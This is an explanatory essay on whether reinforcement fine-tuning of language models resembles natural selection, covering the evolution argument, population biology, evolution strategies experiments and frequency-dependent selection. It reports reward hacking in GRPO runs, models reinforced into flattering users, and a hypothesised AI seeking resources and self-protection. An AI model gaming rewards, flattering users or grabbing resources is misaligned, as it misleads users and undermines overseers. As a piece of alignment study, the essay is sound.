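# Single-lineage training versus population-based natural selection

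## The evolution argument and the two processes it compares

In natural selection, inherited traits become more common in a population because the individuals that carry them leave more offspring than others do. Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage in building a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Both processes shape a complex system based on its results, without anyone designing its inner parts, and writers on AI risk have long compared them. In the best-known comparison, called the evolution argument, they reason that a trained AI may not pursue what its developers trained it for, just as humans do not pursue reproductive success even though evolution selected them for it.

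Natural selection acts on a population of variants that exist at the same time, each of which can leave more or fewer copies than the others. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually works on a single set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a language model turns an input into an output. Each round of training changes those weights slightly, and there is no rival set that could replace them. The evolution argument applies a lesson from natural selection to fine-tuning, so the argument's strength depends a good deal on whether the population had anything to do with that lesson.

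### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection requires that individuals differ from one another (variation), that offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that differ (heredity), and that those traits affect how many surviving offspring an individual leaves (differential reproduction).

Suppose a wood has equal numbers of light and dark moths and, for simplicity, that each moth inherits its colour from a single parent. Birds find the light moths more easily, so a light moth leaves three surviving offspring on average and a dark moth leaves four. In the next generation 57% of the moths are dark, and after seven generations 88% are. The proportions change without any individual moth changing colour or needing to know anything about camouflage.

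Biologists call an individual's expected reproductive success its fitness, which is three for the light moths and four for the dark. Fitness is an expected value because luck also affects reproduction, and even a well-camouflaged moth can die by accident. Whether a type of moth spreads depends on its fitness relative to its rivals'. The light moths shrink as a share of the population beside the dark moths, but they would spread beside rivals with a fitness of two.

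An animal's genes reach the next generation through its own offspring and through those of its relatives, which carry many of the same genes. Inclusive genetic fitness adds to an animal's own offspring the extra offspring that its help allows relatives to have, each weighted by how closely related the two animals are. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who introduced the idea in 1964, showed that a gene for helping relatives spreads when r × b > c. Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A gene for giving up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more therefore spreads (1.5 against 1), while a gene for doing the same for a cousin does not (0.375 against 1). Writers on AI who say that evolution "optimized" humans for a single thing usually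 mean inclusive genetic fitness.

### One step of reinforcement fine-tuning

A language model starts with random weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the first stage of training as an automated procedure that adjusts each weight slightly according to whether it raised or lowered the probability of the correct output, and repeats this billions of times. This procedure, gradient descent, computes for every weight at once which direction of change would improve the result, then moves all the weights a small step that way. The finished weights define a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs. The model draws each answer at random from that distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question.

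Reinforcement fine-tuning then uses rewards to change the policy. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) describes one variety, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores each finished answer and training aims to maximize the expected score.

In a single training step, for example, the model receives a maths problem and samples four answers, which researchers call rollouts. The checker finds the first and last correct and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The training program then subtracts the average, 0.5, from each reward.

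| Answer | Reward | Reward minus group average | Effect of the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | more likely |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | less likely |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | less likely |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | more likely |

The figure in the third column is the answer's advantage. For each answer, the program works out how every weight would have to move to make that answer more probable. It multiplies this direction by the answer's advantage, so that a negative advantage reverses it, and averages the four results:

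Δθ = η × ¼ × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(answerᵢ | prompt)

Here θ stands for the weights, Aᵢ for the advantage of answer i, and η for a small step size that the developers choose. If the model started with a 50% chance of giving the right answer and a 50% chance of giving a wrong one, a step like this might change those chances to 52.5% and 47.5%.

Subtracting the average scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Without the subtraction, only right answers would change the weights. The update would still point the same way on average, but it would vary more from step to step. Many reinforcement learning methods compare rewards with the predictions of a second network, called a "critic", that learns to predict the reward. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Xu and colleagues call a widely used foundation for training of this kind, uses the group of sampled answers instead. In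 its original form, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in this example turns 0.5 into 1.

As a side effect, the same right answer moves the weights by different amounts depending on the other answers in its group. With subtraction alone, a right answer has an advantage of 0.75 when the other three answers are wrong, but zero when they are all right, in which case the step changes nothing.

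The reward depends only on the final answer, so if answer 1 reached the correct number through a muddled derivation, the training step makes that derivation more likely along with the number.

After the step, the four answers are no longer needed, and one slightly altered set of weights remains to generate the next group. Over thousands of steps, this produces a lineage, a chain of weight settings in which each comes from the one before. Single-lineage training keeps and updates one set of weights, with no rival sets that can replace it. Xu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically trains a single model.

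### The evolution argument in steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, who runs it as president, put forward the evolution argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It takes up chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For". The chapter works largely through stories and examples, but the reasoning comes down to this:

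1. Evolution selected humans for one criterion, passing on their genes.
2. Humans do not pursue that criterion.
3. Training an AI resembles evolution in the respects that matter.
4. So a trained AI may not pursue what its developers trained it for.

The case for premise 1 is that natural selection selects genes by only one criterion. Yudkowsky made the point years earlier in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay with an imaginary "Evolution Fairy" who decides which genes to promote only by counting the copies each one produces. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the book's website, he and Soares likewise treat spreading genes as the single objective of our ancestors' "training".

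Premise 2 is about motives. People use contraception, and they sweeten drinks with sucralose, which tastes like sugar but supplies no energy. Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* makes the modest claim that humans do not literally optimize for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. A couple who badly want children are not a counterexample to this claim, as long as they also want things that lead them to have fewer children.

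Yudkowsky and Soares explain the gap by the order in which things evolved. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any squirrel brain could combine the ideas of winter, food and mating into a plan. Mutation could produce an instinct to bury nuts far more easily than a squirrel that buried nuts in order to spread its genes, so the instinct spread. They say human appetites have the same kind of history. Sweet foods tended to be nutritious, and nutrition helped people have surviving children, so genes that tied pleasure to sweetness spread. The pleasure remained after people learned to make sweet foods with no nutritional value. A taste for sugar is a proxy that tracked fitness only while sweetness and nutrition went together in the environment.

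For premise 3, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection. In their analogy, developers reward outward behaviour and get whatever inner machinery happens to produce it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, describes both gradient descent and natural selection as "optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". The book illustrates this with an AI being trained as a helpful assistant, in a passage that *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes in full. Training happens to produce machinery that points the AI towards, say, cheerful responses from users. Later, when the AI is smarter and has more options, it finds interactions that suit this machinery better than cheerful users did.

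Yudkowsky and Soares see an early case of this in flattery. Training often reinforced language models for flattering the user, and some models kept flattering people who were losing touch with reality. They add that the data could not have distinguished "do what helps the user" from "do what makes the user say you helped", because both fit the record of approving users equally well.

Premise 3 does not require the two processes to match in detail, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out large differences between them. The human genome has about three billion bases, or around 750 megabytes, and everything selection has encoded about building a brain must fit inside it. Each generation adds only a few bits. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of weights directly, on every batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares take this difference as a reason to expect less kindness from AI. They argue that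 a small genome favours simple solutions, and that genuine friendliness is a simpler way of looking like a good friend than a complete guide to faking it, which gradient descent has room for. They rely only on a more limited resemblance, which is that both processes act on behaviour without settling which drives produce it.

Step 4 words the conclusion cautiously ("may not pursue"), but the book states it more strongly. In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes its prediction that AI companies "won't get what they trained for" and its claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Critics dispute each of the three premises, including the idea that evolution ever had a single criterion.

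Premise 1 presupposes a population. In biology, selecting for a criterion means that variants that meet it better displace variants that meet it less well. The squirrel story depends on this process because mutation produced squirrels with many different preferences, and winter killed many of them. Fine-tuning instead uses a gradient to improve a model.

Premise 2 does not mention rivals, though they may have strongly influenced the particular things humans want. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace friendship to the need for allies in a tribe. They also guess that empathy grew out of mental machinery for telling friends from people about to betray them.

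Premise 3 remains, and it depends on what "the respects that matter" means. If it matters only that a process adjusts hidden parts according to visible behaviour, a single lineage is enough. If competition between variants matters too, single-lineage training lacks something the argument depends on.

### The rivalry argument

People often run the evolution argument together with a claim about what kind of drives selection produces. This is a separate argument, and "the rivalry argument" is a fair name for it:

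1. Where variants compete to survive and leave copies, selection favours those that protect themselves, gather resources and get the better of their rivals.
2. AI systems come, or will come, out of competition of that kind.
3. So AI systems will tend to have selfish and dominating drives.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich ask why a superior intelligence would want to dominate anyone. If it came from another planet, they suggest, a natural answer is that it had probably evolved by natural selection. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun accept the link between selection and such drives. But they argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct, which leaves their intelligence free to serve whatever goals people set. Zador and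 LeCun therefore reject step 2, which Dan Hendrycks accepts. According to the summary of his view in *Model Evolution by Natural Selection*, people do the selecting when they modify and spread the models they find most useful.

Breeding hens for egg production is an example of step 1. One of the speakers in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, mentions that choosing the chickens that lay the most eggs in a coop produces aggressive chickens that make their neighbours less productive. Suppose every hen lays five eggs a week, and one hen's bullying cuts her neighbours to four. She now leads the coop without laying more eggs, so the breeder breeds from her. The breeder wanted only eggs but also selected for aggression, because he ranked hens against neighbours whose laying they could affect.

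On the evolution argument, an AI's drives will be strange and hard to foresee, like a taste for sucralose, while on the rivalry argument they will be all too familiar. The two arguments are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a powerful AI to protect itself and take resources, though not because it has rivals. In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, they imagine an AI steering a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI has no survival instinct, but it keeps the robot out of the way of trucks because a wrecked robot can't fetch coffee. Matter and energy are likewise useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky had already argued along these lines in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, under the name instrumental convergence. On this view, an AI that wants only paperclips has reason to gain control of resources whether or not it ever had a competitor.

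Unlike that reasoning, the rivalry argument needs a population, because its first step is about rivals. Single-lineage training produces no rival sets of weights, so anyone who applies the argument to AI has to find the population somewhere else, for instance among several models that train side by side and replace one another, or among the models that companies release and customers choose between.

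## What makes a training process a population

The rivalry argument applies only where variants can displace one another, and it is not always obvious whether training involves such variants. One step of fine-tuning produces several answers to the same problem. A training run produces a series of saved models, and companies run many identical copies of a finished model. Evolution strategies, another training method, tests dozens of slightly altered copies of a model at every step.

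A moth belongs to a lineage, the chain of its ancestors and descendants. It also belongs to a population, because other moths live at the same time and their offspring could have taken the place of its own.

### Minimal and paradigm populations

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave a minimal definition of natural selection in 1970 that requires variation, heredity and differential reproduction. Many odd things meet these conditions, so the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treated them as a minimum requirement. His 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* separates populations that are Darwinian in this minimal sense from paradigm cases, in which selection can build complex adaptations. He calls the range between the two a Darwinian space, and a population's place in it depends on several properties that vary by degree.

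*The Selfish Machine* lists some of these dimensions. Copying has to be faithful but not perfect, because perfect copying produces nothing new. Variation should be abundant. The fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible variant, should be fairly smooth, so that a small change to a variant usually has a small effect on its success. Success should also depend on an individual's own features rather than on accident. In many paradigm cases, only specialised cells reproduce, such as eggs and sperm in animals.

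Marginal cases do not fully meet every condition for natural selection. Computer viruses spread at different rates, but most do not mutate when copied. An empire can grow by taking territory from its neighbours without producing offspring in any clear sense. The cells of a growing body multiply, but which ones survive does not depend on their fitness.

Godfrey-Smith also grades populations by how much one member's reproduction reduces another's. When two strains of bacteria grow in unlimited broth, the faster strain's share rises, which is enough for selection in the minimal sense, but the slower strain can keep multiplying unharmed. When the supply of sugar is fixed, every cell that one strain adds leaves less for the other. The rivalry argument depends on this kind of competition, because getting the better of a rival helps only when the rival's loss is a gain.

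One can ask of any training process what varies, what passes to the next generation, and what a competitor can replace.

| Case | What varies | What passes on | What can lose its place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moths in a wood | Colour | Colour, from parent to offspring | Light moths, to dark ones |
| Answers sampled from one model | The text | Nothing directly, since new answers come from the updated weights | An answer's probability, but no set of weights |
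| Successive saved models | The weights, over time | Almost all of the weights | Nothing, since each has one successor |
| Identical deployed copies | The conversations they handle | All of the weights | A copy, but only to an identical one |
| Noisy copies around an average | The weights, slightly | The average, to every copy | Nothing, since no copy has offspring |

### Answers, saved models and deployed copies

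Sampled answers come closest to a population if one treats each possible answer as a type and its probability as its share. Probabilities add up to one, so when one answer becomes more likely, others must become less likely. For a model that stores a separate probability p for every answer, one form of reinforcement learning changes each probability in proportion to p × (r − r̄), where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward. Biologists use the same formula, called the replicator equation, to describe how a type's share of a population changes.

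An answer does not produce further answers, because the model's weights produce all of them. A language model has no separate store for each answer, so rewarding one derivation also makes similar derivations more likely, even in problems the model has not yet seen. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much the members of a group differ as policies. For a group of answers in GRPO, this measure is exactly zero, however different the texts look, because the same policy generated every answer. The competing answers are all possible outputs of one model, and a drive to survive or dominate would have to be in its weights, which have no competitor.

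Saved models, or checkpoints, differ in their weights, and each inherits nearly everything from the one before, so they form a lineage. A later checkpoint replaces an earlier one whether or not it scores better, because the training program continues from wherever the last step ended. Developers may look back over a run and release the checkpoint that did best on some test. That is a choice between variants, but it happens once, and the chosen checkpoint need not have any descendants. If developers instead kept training several checkpoints in parallel and let strong ones replace weak ones, they would have a population, as in population-based training.

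Thousands of deployed copies of a model can run at once, and their number rises and falls with demand, but they all have the same weights, so replacing one copy with another doesn't change the weights in use. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, they resemble a computer virus, which is copied without variation. Copying errors are unlikely to supply variation, because developers can check a file of weights against the original, and a damaged copy has no particular way to become the master file. If copies accumulate different notes or instructions and pass them on, however, the notes could vary and spread even though the weights stay the same.

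### When a population moves as one type

Natural evolution can resemble single-lineage training. When useful mutations are very rare, the members of a population are almost always all the same type. Occasionally a better mutant appears and takes over, making the population uniform again. Population geneticists call this regime strong selection and weak mutation.

Suppose a flask always holds 10,000 bacteria, and one birth in ten million brings a mutation that speeds up reproduction by 2%. Such a mutant appears about once in 1,000 generations. Most of these mutants die out by chance while still rare. By a standard approximation, the chance of taking over is twice the advantage, here 4%, so a successful mutant appears about once in 25,000 generations. It then takes roughly 900 generations to spread through the flask. More than 95% of the time, the bacteria are all alike in this respect, so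 one could write the flask's history as a list of types, each descended from the one before.

If mutations are a hundred times more common, a successful mutant arises about every 250 generations, long before the previous one has finished spreading. Several improved lines then grow at once and compete with one another. Because the bacteria do not exchange genes, an improvement can be lost when its line dies out.

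Even in the slow regime, each new type has to displace the old one while both live in the same flask and eat the same sugar. A mutant that poisoned its neighbours could take over without being any better at digesting sugar, if the poison benefited it enough. When a training program overwrites one set of weights with the next, the old weights do not compete with the new ones, so a change that helped only by harming the old weights would bring no reward.

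### Selection as a gradient step

The slow regime also explains why selection and gradient descent can look so similar. Suppose a mutation is equally likely to move a trait up or down by 0.1, and an upward move gives an advantage of 2%. An upward mutant then has a 4% chance of taking over the population, while a downward mutant almost never does. The average move per mutation is therefore ½ × 0.04 × 0.1, or 0.002 upwards. If the fitness slope were twice as steep, the advantage would be 4%, the chance of taking over 8% and the average move 0.004. So the population climbs at a speed proportional to the slope, as gradient descent does, without anyone calculating the slope.

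Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, derives approximate gradient steps from mutation and selection, under simplifying assumptions and in the limit where the steps are very small. One assumption is a fixed fitness function, which scores each genome regardless of what else is alive. His first model follows a single type that changes through trial and error. A second, less rigorous model has a population whose members exchange genes.

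A critic replied that the equivalence means little because the randomness in Sourbut's model has a different distribution from the randomness in gradient descent, and the step sizes also behave differently. The critic's more interesting objection is that a population spread over a region of a neural network's landscape should break up into many separate strands and soon look like a collection of gradient-descent runs instead of one.

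A saddle point is like a mountain pass, with higher ground to the north and south and lower ground to the east and west. If a population climbing towards higher fitness sits across the pass, its northern members do best by going north and its southern members by going south. The population eventually splits into two groups on two mountains, whereas a single climber has to take one route or the other.

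Sourbut acknowledged that he had not shown that the randomness matches. He considered the step size a minor detail because practical training methods already alter it. He also acknowledged that his second model rules out splitting by assuming that members exchange genes so thoroughly that everyone's ancestry eventually mixes. Real species sometimes split even when genes move between them, he noted, but he thought this irrelevant to the analogy.

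The two largely agree that natural populations can split and a single training run cannot, but they disagree over whether we can still learn anything useful from a model without splitting. We probably can for the evolution argument, because the derivation supports the claim that both processes adjust hidden parts according to results, which is the limited resemblance that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. The derivation does not support the rivalry argument, because its fixed fitness function excludes any effect of rivals on one another's success.

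### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies come closer than anything so far to training by mutation. The earliest version, described by Ingo Rechenberg in 1965, compared one parent with one altered offspring and kept the better one. This is a small-scale version of the slow regime, since the offspring could replace its parent. Modern versions still make altered copies but use the results differently.

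Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a modern version to all the weights of language models with up to 14 billion of them. At each step, their program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a little random noise to every weight in each copy. The copies attempt the task and receive rewards. The program then moves the original weights by a weighted average of the 30 noise patterns:

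Δθ = α × (1/N) × Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, before the program scales it down by a factor σ (0.001 in the main experiments). N is the number of copies and α the step size. Zᵢ is the copy's reward in standardized form, meaning the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average of the group. For a model with a single weight and only four copies, a step might look like this:

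| Copy | Noise (ε) | Reward | Standardized reward (Z) | Z × ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1.2 | 0.6 | +1.41 | +1.70 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.1 | 0.4 | −1.41 | +1.56 |

The last column averages about 0.81, so a step size of 0.0005 raises the weight by about 0.0004. The worst copy contributes almost as much to this increase as the best one, because its weight was lowered and it did badly, which is evidence for raising the weight. Natural selection has no counterpart to this, since an unfit moth leaves few offspring but never offspring with the opposite traits.

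To save memory, the program creates each copy temporarily by adding noise to the original weights in place, then scores it and subtracts the same noise. It keeps only the copy's reward and the random seed that regenerates the noise. During scoring, every copy picks its most probable next word, so copies differ in reward only because their weights differ. Earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more for far smaller networks, and most researchers thought the method could not work for models with billions of weights.

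#### The Countdown results

Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with three billion weights, solved 10.0% of the puzzles before tuning. Tuning with GRPO in groups of 30 answers raised this to 32.5%, and tuning with evolution strategies instead raised it to 60.5%.

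A February 2026 revision added stronger reinforcement learning baselines. The best of them reached 43.8% on the same model, reducing evolution strategies' lead from 28 points to about 17. Evolution strategies still came first on all seven models, though by less than one point on the smallest (14.4% against 13.5%). They used the same settings throughout, while the researchers tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning experiment. On standard mathematics tests, evolution strategies were competitive with the best reinforcement learning models but not clearly ahead.

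Other groups have not found such a large advantage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were three or four points or less, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports 78.6% with evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO on a newer four-billion-weight model. These results suggest that the methods perform about equally well and that the size of any lead depends heavily on how carefully researchers set up the competing method.

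#### Reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-weight model to give short answers. The reward measured only brevity, so a model could score well with very short but useless answers, a problem known as reward hacking. With GRPO, the model sometimes did this, producing a few nonsensical symbols, when the researchers applied no penalty or only a very small one for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Evolution strategies had no such penalty and produced no hacking in the reported runs, at similar or slightly higher average rewards (0.889 and 0.919, against 0.867 and 0.871 for the GRPO settings that hacked).

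They offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO explores by choosing each word at random, so a long series of choices gives the model many chances to stumble on a trick, which training then reinforces. Evolution strategies add randomness only once, to the weights, and each copy then answers without further randomness. The second is that evolution strategies raise the average reward of many nearby models. A trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights fails in most of the noisy copies, so it adds little to that average. Similarly, in biological populations with high mutation rates, selection favours types whose mutants also do well.

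Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from one model with one artificial reward and four runs per setting. A somewhat larger penalty also stopped the hacking under GRPO, with a reward of 0.911. The second explanation covers only tricks that break when the weights change slightly. A broad habit such as flattering the user might well survive such changes, in which case averaging over many slightly altered copies would not discourage it.

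#### Why thirty copies still make one lineage

The researchers call the 30 copies a population, as is usual in this field. The copies vary in their weights, and therefore in reward, but they don't reproduce. The program discards every copy after scoring it, including the best, so none can replace the original or have descendants of its own. The next 30 copies all start from the new average.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They trained a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, and at each step they counted how many of the 30 copies scored better than the original. Early in training, a fair number did. Later none did, but the original kept improving. Selection between whole variants could not work like this. Under Rechenberg's rule of keeping the better model, the original would have won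 every comparison, and training would have stopped.

In a space with billions of dimensions, a random step of this size does damage in almost any direction. The damage is roughly the same for every copy, so it largely cancels when the program compares them, and the remaining differences show which directions are slightly less bad. Averaging keeps the useful part of the step the same size, while the random part shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. Smaller noise did produce some copies that beat the original, but the model learned less from it because the differences between copies were mostly accidental.

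Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, with its noise scaled down to the size of a normal step. The model improved, but clearly less than with the average. So the method works better when it uses all the copies to estimate how reward changes around the current model than when it selects the best one. In the basic version, the expected step follows the gradient of the average reward across the cloud of copies, so evolution strategies are an example of Sourbut's link between mutation and gradient steps.

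The averaging also builds in what his second model assumes. Suppose the original sits on a mountain pass, and copies on the north and south sides score equally well. A population would leave descendants on both sides. In evolution strategies, the two opposite contributions cancel, so the average stays on the pass until chance tips it one way, and then the whole model moves that way. In Godfrey-Smith's paradigm cases, an individual inherits from one or two parents. Each new set of weights in evolution strategies has one true parent, plus 30 small corrections, about half of which point away from the copies that supplied them.

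Keeping the copies would have some value. Ba and colleagues prove that a set of answers, one from each of several different models, is at least as likely to include a correct one as the same number of answers from a single model with the same average success rate. If one model solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, at least one of them succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 75% for two attempts by a model with a 50% success rate. Evolution strategies discard this variety at the end of each step, though Ba and colleagues show that the final model can keep part of the benefit under certain conditions.

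Experiments suggest that evolution strategies leave a model with a broader range of answers than reinforcement learning does. A three-billion-weight Llama model trained on school mathematics with evolution strategies averaged 80.4% across six tests when it had 32 attempts at each question, compared with 77.0% after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 78.6% before any tuning. With one attempt, GRPO was ahead, by 47.1% to 45.9%. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights, and evolution strategies usually matched reinforcement learning at two attempts. The broader range of answers still comes from one set of weights, so it does not mean that several kinds of model have survived.

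#### Drift and forgetting

One feature of natural populations does carry over. Chance moves the average of a trait in a finite population, even when selection has no effect on the trait, and it does so more strongly when the population is small. Hoy and colleagues show that evolution strategies behave in the same way. In directions that make no difference to the reward, the weights follow a random walk, and the expected square of the distance travelled is

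α² × d × T / N

where d is the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. After training on one task, the weights had moved 87 times as far as under GRPO. A random walk should double its distance when the number of steps quadruples, and after four tasks of equal length the distance had gone from 87.3 to 173.0. Dailey and colleagues estimate that for each unit of movement in a useful direction, one step moves the weights about 15,000 units in useless ones.

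So much aimless movement probably does some harm. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown puzzles and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of everyday reasoning. Countdown performance levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. They attribute the decline to the size and spread of the changes to the weights.

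Later work makes that explanation less certain. Hoy and colleagues found that training for 300 steps per task led to clear losses on earlier tasks, while 100 steps mostly did not. Even the shorter runs lowered a general knowledge score from 77.5% to 73.8%, though they improved the model's ability to follow instructions. Ba and colleagues also saw the weights move more than 40 times as far as under GRPO, yet performance on unrelated tests generally held up. They could undo most of the weight changes, keeping only the largest, with little effect on the trained task. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so their results fit either explanation. A test that varied the number of examples and steps separately would help settle the question.

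## Frequency-dependent selection

Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness changes with how common it and its rivals are, as often happens in nature. The light and dark moths had fitnesses of three and four whatever the mix of colours. But if birds learned to look for the colour they met most often, dark moths would lose their advantage as they spread, and light moths would recover.

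Under negative frequency dependence, a type does worse as it becomes more common. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average eight offspring and the females two. Parents that produce sons then have more grandchildren, so sons become more common, and the advantage of producing them disappears once the sexes are equal in number.

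Under positive frequency dependence, a type does better as it spreads. A long-tailed male gains more when more females prefer long tails. A female with that preference gains too, because her sons inherit the tails that other females like. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, trace both ideas to the geneticist Ronald Fisher.

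### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Male snakes of many species wrestle over mates without using their fangs. Biologists used to explain such restraint by saying unlimited fighting would harm the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) doubted that selection for the good of the species could explain so much, and asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

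"The Logic of Animal Conflict" (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) simulates contests between five fighting styles, scoring 60 for a win and −100 for a serious injury. "Hawks" always fight dangerously, and "Mice" retreat from any dangerous attack. In a population that is almost entirely Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so Mice spread. Among Mice, a Hawk averages 80 and a Mouse only 29, so Hawks spread. "Retaliators" fight harmlessly unless the opponent attacks dangerously, in which case they usually respond in kind. They average 29 among themselves, and no other style does better against them.

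From this came the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy such that no rare mutant has higher fitness once most of the population has adopted it. If E(J, I) is the payoff to strategy J against strategy I, then I is an ESS when, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I), or E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The second condition deals with mutants that do equally well while they are rare. If chance makes them common enough to meet one another often, I must do better against them than they do against themselves. Retaliators narrowly fail this test. A Mouse among Retaliators never provokes anyone and earns the same 29, so Mice can become more common by chance. Once they exceed about 7% of the population, a fifth style that occasionally tests its opponent with a dangerous attack does better than the Retaliators.

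### The hawk-dove game

A simpler game with two strategies shows how a mixture can be stable. Two animals meet over a prize worth 4. Hawks fight until one is injured and loses 6, while doves display and never fight. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 6, for an average of −1. When two doves meet, they share the prize or each win it half the time.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
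| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 2 |

If a fraction h of the population are hawks, an animal meets a hawk with probability h, so the average payoffs are

hawk: −h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 5h
dove: 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h

Hawks and doves do equally well when the hawks' share, h, is 2/3. Hawks spread when their share is below this and doves spread when it is above, so the population returns to two thirds hawks after any disturbance. In general, if the loss from injury is greater than the value of the prize, the hawks' share settles at the prize's value divided by that loss.

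When two animals in three are hawks, hawks and doves both average 0.67, although a population of doves would average 2. The average over the whole population is 2 − 3h², where h is the fraction of hawks, so it falls with every additional hawk. When one animal in three is a hawk, hawks average 2.33 and doves 1.33. In a population of 100, a dove that turned hawk would then gain about 1, but the others would together lose about 3 because they would meet hawks more often. Hawks would still spread, because selection depends on the individual's gain and not on the loss to the others.

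Svensson and Connallon credit the geneticist Sewall Wright with first recognizing that frequency-dependent selection can lower a population's average fitness. They split the change in average fitness into two parts. The part due to fitter types replacing less fit ones is never negative, but the part due to the new mix's effect on everyone's fitness can be negative and large enough to outweigh it. Because fitness depends on the mix of types, the population isn't climbing a fixed fitness landscape, which is one reason critics dispute that evolution had a single target.

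Maynard Smith and Price noted that a stable mix can consist of individuals that follow different strategies, or of individuals that each vary their behaviour from contest to contest. Playing hawk in two thirds of contests meets the formal definition of an ESS, because hawks and doves do no better against an animal using this strategy than another animal using it does, and such an animal does better against a hawk than another hawk does, and better against a dove than another dove does.

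Like a population, a language model's policy can contain a mixture, in this case of answers, with each answer's probability as its share. Single-lineage training therefore doesn't rule out frequency dependence. Whether it occurs depends on the reward.

### Fixed rewards and falling rewards

A fixed reward depends only on the task and the output, like the mark for a maths answer. Suppose a model can answer with strategy A, which earns 1, or strategy B, which earns 0.9. Under the replicator equation, A's share p grows at the rate

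p(1 − p)(1 − 0.9)

which is positive for every mix of the two. If each round of training multiplies the odds of A by e^0.1, or about 1.105, A goes from 10% to 99% in 68 rounds. It approaches 100% without quite reaching it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent on a policy like this follows a slightly different equation from the replicator's, and that a variant called natural gradient ascent reproduces the replicator's exactly. Both drive A towards 100%.

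Now suppose each strategy's reward falls by 0.5 times its own share, perhaps because users tire of hearing the same kind of answer. If p is A's share, A's reward is 1 − 0.5p and B's is 0.9 − 0.5(1 − p).

| Share of A | Reward for A | Reward for B | Direction of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.50 | towards A |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.85 | towards B |

The mix settles at 60% A and 40% B, although A does better than B when the two are equally common. As in the hawk-dove game, the mix settles away from the point where the average is highest, which is 55% A, though the difference in the average is tiny here (0.7025 at 55% A against 0.70 at 60%).

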